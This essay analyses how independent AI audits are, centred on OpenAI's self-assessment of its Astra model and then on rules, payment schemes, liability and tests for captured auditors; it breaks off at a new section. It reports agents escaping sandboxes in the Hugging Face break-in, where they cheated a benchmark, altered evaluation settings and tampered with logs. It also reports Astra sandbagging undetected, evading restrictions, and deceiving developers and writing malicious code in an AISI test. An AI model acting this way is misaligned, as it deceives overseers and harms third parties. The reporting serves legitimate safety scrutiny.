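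OpenAI rates its models' dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023. The rating "Critical" is above "High". In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened (well-defended) critical systems, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

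On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which it had not yet released. By 1 September it had decided that Astra met the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model two days later with a system card, a long document describing the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI controlled nearly every step:

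| Step | Who took it |
|---|---|
| Wrote the framework and set the threshold | OpenAI |
| Ran the cybersecurity tests before release | OpenAI, plus the security company Irregular |
| Rated the model Critical | OpenAI |
| Judged the safeguards good enough for release | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Published the result | OpenAI |

The strongest evidence came from OpenAI's own security experts. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), they gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and some ordinary research tools, then supervised it without offering any ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the experts found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. In a separate test, Astra went from an ordinary user's account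 to full control of a hardened operating system in under 12 hours.

The benchmark scores are less convincing. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks, but it may have memorized some of the answers. In one task, it couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it used a different published flaw it had memorized. OpenAI then built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

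Outsiders can't repeat the experts' tests because OpenAI withheld the products' names and the details of the attacks. Withholding them is sensible while the flaws may still be unpatched, but it means readers have to trust OpenAI on the most important evidence.

### What outsiders could confirm

Irregular's results supported a large increase in ability but did not clearly support a Critical rating. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on the "Hard" challenges rose from 17 to 39 percent, while neither model solved any of the "Elite" ones. According to the system card, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

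Both conditions for a Critical rating involve hardened targets, so a company that wanted a lower rating could have cited Irregular's results. It could also have argued that one browser and one operating system aren't "many" systems. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, but its own threshold was vague enough to allow either.

The US government also reviewed Astra before release. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the voluntary review a "productive process". Officials can get up to 30 days with a model under the review framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites people briefed on the framework who say a company's own employees would have limited access to the model during that time. The White House isn't publishing the framework, which reportedly has no clear definition of a national security risk.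 The system card's account of outside testing contains no findings from the review, so the review gives buyers little to rely on.

The best outside support for the rating came in December, three months after the release, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its simulated company network. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's security design had been reviewed, and the models found a way in that AISI hadn't deliberately planted. This particularly supports the second condition. The evidence isn't conclusive, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

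### What is a self-rating worth?

A company usually has more to gain from calling its product safe than dangerous, so OpenAI's rating of Astra is fairly believable. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and at first it let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced security work. It also warned customers that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

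The rating had some commercial value too, because OpenAI sells cybersecurity services and a Critical rating shows security teams that the model behind them is very capable. But that value probably didn't outweigh the cost of the delays, and AISI's later results make it unlikely that OpenAI simply exaggerated.

OpenAI also judged that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, and this second judgement was in its commercial interest. The public can read only a summary of the internal report behind it, because OpenAI withheld details that could help attackers. OpenAI's cautious rating of Astra's abilities therefore doesn't show that it was equally cautious in judging the safeguards.

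When a vendor rates its own model, a low-danger rating is much weaker evidence than a high-danger one. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a new model is dangerous, and that the vendor's tests detect 90 percent of dangerous models and never flag a safe one. If the vendor always reports what it finds, the chance of danger after a low rating is 9 percent. If it reports only 60 percent of its bad results and gives a low rating in the other cases, that chance is 32 percent. A high rating would be equally convincing in both cases, because the vendor never calls a safe model dangerous.

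OpenAI rated Astra lower in two other areas. It rated the model High rather than Critical for biological and chemical risks, and below High for the ability to speed up AI research. For the biological rating, OpenAI retired two of its three tests for Critical abilities and added three new ones, with preliminary thresholds based partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests now in use. Its closest result was 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60.

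OpenAI had reasonable grounds for changing the tests. One of the retired tests had a computer setting whose name gave away part of the answer, and some trial versions of the model detected this. But a company that writes the tests, sets the pass marks and replaces tests between models has many ways to reach the rating it wants. An outsider would need to know whether OpenAI set the pass marks before or after seeing the scores.

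The model itself could also make a low rating unreliable by sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85 to 69 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading Astra's reasoning caught less than 11 percent of the questions on which Astra had sandbagged. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did this covertly. The tests show that a low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because a model can hide an ability it has but can't fake a working attack on a browser. They don't show that Astra sandbags without instructions.

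### OpenAI's models test OpenAI's models

Much of the testing described in the system card was itself the work of AI:

| Job | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Try to trick Astra into giving forbidden help | GPT-Red and other attacking models |
| Imitate the replies of software tools in simulated work | A language model |
| Judge whether the simulated work looked real | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Look for signs that Astra was gaming its tests | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
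| Judge from Astra's reasoning and actions what it had done | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Check that attacks in one benchmark used the intended flaw | An AI agent |

People couldn't do all of this testing by hand. Part of the automated search for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. The largest behaviour test replayed 54,218 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, and a monitor scored how the new model, Astra, handled the last step of each. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as evidence that Astra is better aligned, meaning more likely to do what its developers and users intend.

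Some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could have occurred because Astra revealed less, rather than because it behaved better. The monitor judged misbehaviour from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts. OpenAI also found that Astra's chain of thought was shorter than its predecessor's and less likely to contain incriminating information.

Astra probably did improve, because tests of its actions also suggest improvement. When it ran into a warning or an access restriction while working, it tried to get around it 19 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the number of flags isn't a reliable measure of how much it improved.

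OpenAI's monitors may also share Astra's blind spots, since models from the same company tend to make the same mistakes. For half the prompts in its jailbreak tests, OpenAI took the useful precaution of using an attacking model that it hadn't used to generate Astra's training data. This reduces the risk that Astra had merely learned to resist one familiar attacker, but it doesn't replace testing against an attacker built by someone else.

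Anthropic uses its models in much the same way. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, describes audits in which Claude models test the new model in simulated situations and score its behaviour. Anthropic also disclosed there that engineers had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that ran the model's own evaluations, and acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to influence the results.

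### An outside test gives a different answer

OpenAI and AISI both tested whether Astra would attack computers without permission. OpenAI gave it extremely hard hacking problems and planted a vulnerable, off-limits system nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted system in 55 percent of runs, while Astra never did.

In a different test, AISI gave Astra a difficult security exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and simulated everything on the other side of the connection. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra went outside the exercise's scope in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent. It wrote malicious code for simulated open-source projects and invented identities to deceive the developers. When the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access, it went outside the scope in 2 of 500 runs.

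AISI doesn't know how much it matters that Astra often suspected the environment was simulated. The model might behave better if it believed real people would be harmed. But a buyer who saw only OpenAI's test result would have had a much better impression of Astra. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing AISI's result in its system card, and for warning that the absence of attacks in its own test didn't prove that Astra would always respect limits.

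### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators from METR and Redwood Research got a rarer kind of access, to records of what the agents had done inside OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly confined to its own sandbox, had used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours, the agents had developed a cheat that worked throughout the hacking benchmark they were taking. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and some altered evaluation settings. Agents also tried to tamper with logs, so auditors need records that the agents can't change.

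The inquiry gave the public an account that OpenAI hadn't written. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise. Few audit reports tell readers this much about what the client removed.

But OpenAI set the period under investigation, 7 to 13 July, and could have refused to allow any inquiry. The investigators at OpenAI lacked the powers of air-crash investigators in the United States, who work for a government board that can demand evidence and publish its findings without the airline's consent.

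The Decoder reports that METR had already asked AI companies to log all such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth. METR would prefer that independent researchers do the investigating, or at least review the company's own investigation. It had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, so the Hugging Face inquiry examined only a small part of the problem.

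### What access do outside evaluators get, and who pays them?

Outside evaluators had very different access to Astra and to OpenAI's records:

| Evaluator | Type of organisation | Access |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Government research institute | Astra and its reasoning, but too little time to finish some planned tests |
| Apollo Research | AI safety evaluator | A near-final version for three days, with visible reasoning for two |
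| SecureBio | Biosecurity nonprofit | Early versions, including one trained not to refuse requests |
| Four testing firms | Private organisations | A special interface showing which safeguards had blocked an attack |
| METR and Redwood Research | Nonprofits | Records of the July incident, during six days at OpenAI |

In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But across all of Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how long it was allowed to think. Because of this awareness and the short time available for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

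Unlike the four outside firms, OpenAI's own testers could see the model's full reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies, which made weaknesses easier to find. They found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks, and OpenAI then added protections against them. The outside firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. This may mean that the safeguards were strong by then, or that the firms had too little information to break them.

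In August 2026 OpenAI tightened security around Astra by using isolated test environments and restricting network access. It also promised to recommend security controls to outside testers for their riskier work, and to let government agencies and "select AI safety organizations" test the model. Letting anyone test Astra without such precautions would have been reckless after the Hugging Face break-in. However, these precautions could make testing too expensive for small evaluators, and OpenAI still chooses who takes part.

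The evaluators' funding also varies. Taxpayers fund AISI, which is part of a British government department. METR relies on donations and has a policy of not taking payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free use of models and computing credits. OpenAI doesn't disclose in the system card what it paid Irregular or the four testing firms. Without those figures, outsiders can't estimate how much an evaluator would lose by upsetting OpenAI.

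Evaluators also differ in how well they could cope with losing access. AISI can probably risk annoying a vendor, because it has government backing and other work to do, but a small organisation that exists to test the newest models may not be able to.

### A proposal for frontier auditing

In January 2026, before any of these events, Miles Brundage and more than forty co-authors proposed regular outside audits of the most advanced AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

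| Level | How much the auditor can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly how a particular system behaves, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum |
| 2 | More about the company as a whole, with more private information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| 3 | A wider range of risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
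| 4 | That the company hasn't deceived the auditor in any significant way | Not yet feasible |

The outside tests of Astra look like Level 1, because they examined a model and not the company's wider practices. METR's inquiry had some features of Level 2, since it used internal records, but it covered only one incident.

Under the proposal, auditors could interview staff and examine a model's internal workings, its training, the company's use of computing power and the company's records of safety decisions. Especially sensitive material might go only to a few auditors working on the company's premises. An audit's conclusions would expire automatically when the facts behind them changed, which could happen within days.

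To protect independence, the proposal calls for auditors to disclose their financial ties and for standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. It also recommends cooling-off periods, during which people who leave an AI company can't audit it and auditors can't take jobs with the companies they examined. These periods would exclude former employees, who often know best where to look. Brundage himself worked at OpenAI until 2024.

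Another safeguard is to limit how much of an auditor's revenue can come from one client. The international ethics code for accountants requires extra precautions when a listed company provides more than 15 percent of an audit firm's fees for two years running. Such a limit would be hard to meet in frontier AI. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15 percent, and there are hardly that many such developers. The firm would have to take other work or find other funding.

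Some of the proposal's co-authors work for METR, Apollo and other organisations that could gain from more outside auditing. Their argument is still strong, because financial auditors and product-testing laboratories already examine confidential information and publish conclusions that others rely on. But almost none of the proposal's higher levels have been tried on an AI company, so it's unclear whether outsiders could detect serious deception.

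The main alternative is internal audit, in which a company's own staff check other teams' work. Internal auditors can start before a model is finished and follow it every day, while Apollo had three days. They can also see secrets that no company would give an outsider. In a well-run company, they report to the board instead of the managers they examine. But the board still decides what to publish, and it has the same interest in a successful release as the managers do.

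A company can gain from both internal and outside audits, because internal auditors are better placed to find problems early and outsiders are freer to report the ones that remain. An outside auditor could also save time by using the internal team's records and rechecking a sample of its results. This would work only if the outside auditor chose the sample and saw the tests that the company decided not to publish. Outside auditors generally can't insist on either unless a contract or the law gives them the right.

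## Which rules and ways of paying could keep an audit independent?

None of the main rules on AI or auditing covers which AI model an auditor may use, and several leave AI vendors to assess themselves. Among ways of paying auditors, a common fund that assigns them at random would probably protect their independence best, and cheap AI would let such a fund check every audit twice. But governments have lately required less outside assessment. In 2026 the European Union postponed its main checks on high-risk AI, and the United States suspended outside security assessments of defence contractors.

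### What the rules require of auditors

The EU AI Act regulates AI mainly according to its use. Before a company sells a system for a high-risk use, such as screening job applicants, the system must be checked against the Act's requirements. For most of these uses, the company does the check itself, which the Act calls internal control. Some systems, mainly those that identify people from biometric data such as their faces, may need a check by a notified body, an outside assessor that a national government has approved. The company normally chooses the notified body and pays it.

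These requirements don't apply yet because the first amendments to the Act, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. One reason for the delay was to make the technical standards available to companies before they must comply.

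The Act doesn't require outside audits of general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT-6. A voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, partly fills the gap. *AI Audits*, a 2025 policy memo, explains that under the code, outside evaluators should be qualified, have suitable access and work without interference from the developer. The code also recommends regular outside security reviews. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. But a developer with no outside results can still follow the code by explaining why it has none.

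Ghanem and Al-Bander checked several rules for mention of the auditor's model. They found none in Article 43 of the AI Act, which governs the choice between internal control and a notified body, or in ISO/IEC 42006, the 2025 standard for firms that certify how companies manage AI. The ISO standard does cover the certifiers' impartiality. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but its definition of independence concerns only the auditor's ties to other companies.

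Financial regulators have looked more closely at AI tools, mainly at how auditors supervise them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors of American listed companies, stresses that people must keep supervising what generative AI produces. Britain's Financial Reporting Council found that none of the six largest audit firms formally monitored how its automated tools affected audit quality. The AICPA concentrates on accountants' independence and their dealings with their tool suppliers.

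The US Securities and Exchange Commission's independence rules bar most direct business relationships between an auditor and a listed client, but let the auditor buy the client's products as an ordinary customer. An accounting firm that paid the usual price for an AI vendor's model could therefore use it to audit that vendor without breaking this rule.

A rule requiring auditors to disclose which models they used would be easy to write. Ghanem and Al-Bander think New York City could add such a condition with a modest change to its law. A ban on using the auditee's model would be harder to write, because vendors release new models every few months and don't always reveal what those models have in common. It could also rule out the best auditor for ordinary coding flaws, which models often catch in their own work. Disclosure would at least let buyers decide when a shared model matters.

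### The complaint that OpenAI broke California's law

Since the start of 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework. An earlier draft would also have required a yearly outside audit from 2030, but legislators removed this in September 2025. Developers must disclose the extent to which they involved third-party evaluators, but they don't have to involve any. New York's legislators also dropped a yearly audit from their bill, the RAISE Act, and relied instead on published safety plans, test records and the reporting of serious incidents within 72 hours.

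In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking California's law at least three times that year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, describes the complaint. In May, OpenAI had published the document that the law requires, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company promised there to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories:

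- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system

OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. It did rate both models under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that framework doesn't assess loss of control.

OpenAI says it is confident that it has complied. It describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its safety work, and the newer document as an explanation of how that work meets legal requirements. This explains why the company has two frameworks, but not why it left out the tiers it had promised in the newer one.

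The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so three violations could cost OpenAI $3 million. That is a weak deterrent if complying would delay a major release, even when the violation is certain to be discovered.

The Midas Project could make its case by comparing OpenAI's promise with its published system cards. If OpenAI had put Astra in the lowest tier for loss of control, the group would have found no problem this way, even if the rating was wrong. SB 53 therefore lets outsiders catch missing paperwork, but they would need an audit to tell whether an assessment is sound.

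OpenAI has also argued about what its own rules mean. In February, as Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026) reports, the Midas Project made a similar allegation about an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity, and the Midas Project said this should have triggered extra safeguards. OpenAI replied that these were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, though it admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* objects that AI companies write the standards they are graded against.

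Two 2025 bills, in Illinois and Michigan, would have dealt with this problem. Each year, an outside auditor would have had to check whether a large developer had followed its safety plan and identify any part of the plan too unclear to judge. The developer would have had to give the auditor all the material it reasonably needed and publish the report within 90 days, but the developer would still have chosen the auditor.

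### Two American retreats

The US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, has relied for years on contractors to grade their own security. Contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information score themselves against 110 requirements. A perfect score is 110, and a contractor that fails enough requirements can score below zero.

The department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme was meant to add outside assessment. Its first phase, which began in November 2025, made self-assessment a condition of winning contracts. The second, due a year later, would have required contractors to hire approved private assessors. The Department of War suspended the second phase on 13 July 2026, leaving self-assessments and a small number of government-led assessments.

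The main reason was cost. Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* quotes the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, on "prohibitive compliance costs", especially for small businesses. The department then asked for comments and received over 1,100 responses, more than half of which supported the suspension, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Many came from contractors, who would save money if the requirements were suspended. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term reforms by late October.

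The contractors' own scores appear unreliable. Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, describes a survey of 302 contractors for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services. The average score rose from 33 in 2025 to 51 in 2026, while the share of contractors who were extremely or very confident in their score fell from 89 to 65 percent. The survey was in May, so the suspension can't have caused the fall in confidence. Perhaps the prospect of an outside assessment had made contractors look more carefully at their scores.

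The Cyber AB (2026), which accredits the private assessors, told the department that there is "absolutely no substitute" for third-party verification. Its own work depends on such assessments, so it could be expected to take this view. It is more convincing when it admits, from its own experience, that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment and official assessment that followed. It also points out that security staff who report problems to their managers may seem to be confessing to poor work.

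The Cyber AB's list of its largest costs raises doubts about how much the suspension will save. The Cyber AB paid for an outside IT provider, a special Microsoft cloud service and a practice assessment, and its staff spent a lot of time on documents. Apart from the practice assessment, these are mostly costs of meeting the security requirements, which remain in force. But government staff assessed The Cyber AB, so its list doesn't include the private assessor's fee that an ordinary contractor would pay.

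The federal government no longer generally requires even self-assessment for software. A 2022 policy required all agencies, before using certain outside software, to obtain a signed statement from the producer that it followed secure development practices (Inside Government Contracts, *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement*, 2026). OMB, the White House budget office, ended the policy on 23 January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), OMB called the process "unproven and burdensome" and left each agency to decide what assurance it needs. Agencies may still ask for the signed statement or for a list of a program's components.

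Defence contractors must therefore still assess themselves, while software producers must provide whatever each agency asks for. In both cases officials objected to the burden, and neither decision is evidence that outside assessors did poor work. If AI makes assessments much cheaper, part of that objection will disappear.

PreVeil's *CMMC Reform RFI Proposal* would have contractors sign a self-assessment, an AI evaluate their evidence, and outside and government assessors examine a sample. PreVeil, which sells software to contractors, would probably gain from such a system, but the combination is sensible because examining a sample would test both the contractor and the AI. The audit's independence would depend heavily on whether the contractor could choose the AI.

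### Who should pay?

| Who pays | Who gains from a lenient audit | What cheap AI makes affordable | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditee | The auditee, and an auditor who wants to keep it | A second audit by a rival's model | The auditee shows buyers only the better result |
| The buyer | Staff who have already chosen the supplier | A separate audit of each important supplier | The supplier won't hand over its code |
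| An insurer | Sales staff who want to sign up the customer | A scan of every policyholder | The insurer ignores losses it doesn't cover |
| A common fund | The auditee, and an auditor who skips work | A back-check on every audit | Most auditors in the pool use the same model |
| The state | Officials who want the product quickly | Inspections with far fewer staff | A change of policy ends the inspections |

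If the auditee pays, the cheapest improvement is a second audit. In the Trail of Bits example, a second search by a rival vendor's model would add about $21,000 to the $201,000 fee, compared with $420,000 when people did the searching. The rival would also have a commercial reason to find flaws that the first vendor's model had written or missed. Engineers would have to check more findings, though, and the auditee could still hide the worse report. A contract could prevent this by requiring both auditors to send their results to a third party before the auditee sees them.

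A buyer who pays for an audit has a better reason than the vendor to want the truth, but may not want to fund an audit that benefits every other buyer. Suppose a payroll program has 200 customers, and a reliable audit is worth $2,000 to each. Together they value it at $400,000, but none would spend $201,000 on it alone. Credit-rating agencies may have had the same problem. One common explanation for why they began charging borrowers is that photocopiers let investors share the ratings without paying.

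If AI brought the price below $2,000, each customer could commission its own audit. That would mean 200 audits of the same program, and the supplier would have to show its source code to 200 auditors. Customers would do better to share the cost of two or three audits. They would also need a tool whose terms allow this, because Anthropic's terms for its hosted scanner exclude other companies' code.

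An insurer loses money when a customer suffers a breach, so it also wants to know how secure the customer is. But it bears only part of the loss. Suppose a breach would cost $5 million, the policy would pay $1 million of that, and an audit would cut the yearly chance of a breach by two percentage points. On average, the audit would save the insurer $20,000 a year and everyone combined $100,000. The insurer would pay for a $5,000 audit but not a $50,000 one, even though the $50,000 audit would also be worth the money overall.

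Insurers may also be too harsh, because bad results can justify a higher premium or a refusal to pay. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a policy after a customer overstated its use of multi-factor authentication. A company that fears this may show the insurer's auditor as little as it can. But insurers have an unusually strong reason to avoid relying on one model, because if it missed the same flaw at thousands of policyholders, a single attack could produce thousands of claims. Insurance is also the easiest of these alternatives to start, since it needs no new law.

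A common fund would collect a levy from all audited companies and assign their auditors at random, so companies couldn't choose a lenient auditor or threaten to leave an honest one. In Gujarat, new rules that included this arrangement cut false reports by about 80 percent. The fund would still need back-checks to stop auditors from skipping work.

Cheap AI would help most with back-checking. In the earlier example of an auditor who filed 15 false reports, back-checking 20 percent of audits gave only a 37 percent chance of proving that the auditor had hidden a flaw. Back-checking every audit would raise the chance to 91 percent.

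This works less well if the auditor and the back-checker use the same model. Suppose eight of the ten firms in a pool use one vendor's model. If the fund picks two different firms at random, both will use that model 62 percent of the time. The fund should therefore assign models as well as firms, and avoid the model that wrote the code. It would also have to protect the source code, because more outsiders would see it.

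Even this might not be enough for the most advanced AI systems, because so few vendors make them. OpenAI wouldn't want Anthropic to inspect its unreleased models, and if the two expected to audit each other regularly, each might be lenient in the hope of the same treatment. A fund for frontier AI would probably need its own technical staff, or a model that none of the leading vendors controlled.

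The state can appoint auditors without asking the auditee, and it can compel companies to cooperate. The Cyber AB told the Department of War that building a large enough inspection service inside the department would be infeasible. That may have been true of human inspectors, but a government could now do much of the searching with AI. But officials have their own reasons to be lenient. A defence ministry may want a weapon quickly, and a government may want its AI companies to stay ahead of foreign ones. Public programmes can also end suddenly. The department suspended its requirement for outside certificates after about 2,000 defence contractors had already obtained them.

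Even a state with legal powers may not get the evidence. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations.

Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations show how much this matters. In one case, a regulator appoints the auditor, who uses a different model from the auditee but has to rely on logs the AI's provider could alter. The auditor exposes two of the four kinds of fault at least 86 percent of the time but never exposes the other two. Like their other results, these rest on assumptions, including that the last two kinds leave no usable trace in such logs. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs but doesn't require companies to protect them from tampering.

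### Who is liable when an AI audit misses a flaw?

When an AI audit misses a flaw and an attacker exploits it, the company that ran the software and its customers will usually bear most of the loss, and the AI vendor will probably pay very little. In 2025 the standard business terms of both Anthropic and OpenAI generally limited their liability to what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. A company that had paid a vendor $20,000 in that period and then lost $5 million in a breach could normally recover at most 0.4 percent of its loss from the vendor, even if it could prove the vendor was at fault. Large customers may be able to negotiate better terms.

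A vendor's wealth therefore gives it much less reason to be careful than Dye's model would suggest.

An accountant who signs a SOC 2 report faces more legal risk. The accountant remains responsible for the opinion even if an AI read all the evidence, and a client can sue over careless work. In many American states, a reader can also sue if the accountant knew that reader would rely on the report. If the accountant then tried to recover the money from the AI vendor, the vendor's terms would limit that claim too. A small accounting firm could therefore be liable for a large vendor's mistake and might not have enough money to pay.

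Companies that assess themselves can be liable for what they sign. Under the False Claims Act, the US government can sue a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment and recover three times its losses. Recklessly ignoring the truth counts as knowing. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* warns that inaccurate security scores still expose defence contractors to these suits, and that suspending outside assessments may increase the risk. The Cyber AB replies that the threat of these suits hasn't made self-assessments accurate.

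AI scanning makes it easier to prove what a company knew. A contractor whose scanner missed a flaw can say it honestly believed its score. If the scanner found the flaw and an employee dismissed it, a record of that decision may exist. This should make companies more careful about dismissing findings, but it could also lead some to scan less or delete their records. A law could reduce this temptation by protecting companies that promptly disclose and repair what they find.

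People with no contract may have to rely on the state to sue for them, as California did in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, but missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

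If the court accepts this argument, a vendor could be liable for misleading the public about its own security even if it had no contract with the people harmed. This would give vendors a reason to check their systems before making such claims. They could also avoid the risk by publishing less, which would leave buyers even less informed than they are now.

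## What evidence would show that independence is being preserved?

The best evidence would be test results showing that an auditor finds and reports known flaws equally often, whoever wrote the code and whoever pays for the audit. Such tests are feasible, but a good one needs several hundred planted flaws, and almost nobody publishes tests like this. Companies mostly publish facts about ownership, fees and contracts, which show whether an auditor has a reason to be biased but not whether it is biased.

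### Form and conduct

Evidence of form covers an auditor's position, such as who owns it, who pays it and what its contract lets it publish. Evidence of conduct covers what the auditor does when it finds something its client won't like.

It is much easier to check whether an auditor meets formal independence rules than whether it is independent in practice. Failing the formal check is a useful warning, but passing it proves little. The rules for Gujarat's pollution auditors were strict on paper, and many of their reports were still false.

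Outsiders often can't check even the formal arrangements of an AI audit. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers usually grant access to private information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Outsiders can seldom tell from what developers publish whether someone softened or withheld a bad finding. The proposal recommends a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. This body would be well placed to check auditors' conduct because it could demand records that customers can't.

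Official guidance also tends to cover only formal independence. The British government's AI Risk Management Toolkit, published in September 2026, suggests testing by people independent of the project team. As Ghanem and Al-Bander point out, a public body could follow that advice and still choose testers who use the same model as the system they are testing.

### Eight tests of conduct

A captured auditor is one that favours the company it examines, or the vendor that owns it. Each of these tests could expose one, but each suspicious result also has an innocent explanation:

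| Test | What to measure | What a captured auditor would show | Innocent cause that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded flaws | Share of planted flaws found, and share of those reported | Fewer reports from the favoured vendor's code | That code's flaws are harder to find |
| Back-checks by a rival model or a person | Serious flaws missing from the auditor's report | Many omissions, mostly for favoured clients | The back-checker is more able, or wrong |
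| Same code under different authors' names | Changes in the verdict | Milder verdicts under the favoured name | The model trusts any author with a good reputation |
| Change of payer | The same auditor's results on similar code | More bad news when the auditee isn't paying | The new payer pays more, so the auditor does more work |
| Results bunched just above the pass mark | Share of results that narrowly pass | Far more narrow passes than a back-check finds | Companies repair only what they must |
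| Near-identical reports | Overlap in the tests and results | The same results for very different clients | Standard tests and standard wording |
| Adverse opinions and dropped auditors | Share of adverse opinions, and how many clients then leave | Almost no adverse opinions | Clients fix their problems before the audit |
| Share of findings published | Recorded findings that reach the final report | Serious findings disappear | They were duplicates, false alarms or unsafe to publish |

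Planting flaws is the most informative test because the tester knows the right answer. If an auditor's scanner flags 90 of 100 planted flaws and its report mentions only 60, the auditor can't dismiss the other 30 as false alarms. Ghanem and Al-Bander had to assume that an internal team reports 60 percent of what it catches, but a test like this would measure the real figure.

Scoring should distinguish failed calls from reviews that found nothing. Song checked the records of 900 AI reviews and found that 14 were failed calls that had counted as reviews with no findings. Eight of the 14 came from a single test condition, so they made one model look worse than it was. In an audit, counting failed calls this way would make code look safer than it is.

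A back-checker needs to be independent too. The engineering colleges that rechecked Gujarat's readings held a different class of licence and never worked as auditors for the plants in the study, so they weren't competing for the auditors' clients. A rival AI vendor does compete with the vendor it checks, and its findings may also be wrong. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, OpenAI's Codex reviewed and rewrote Claude's solutions to 116 programming tasks. It repaired three faulty programs and broke 13 working ones. A tester should therefore count a rival's finding against the auditor only after someone has reproduced the attack.

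### Changing the name on the code

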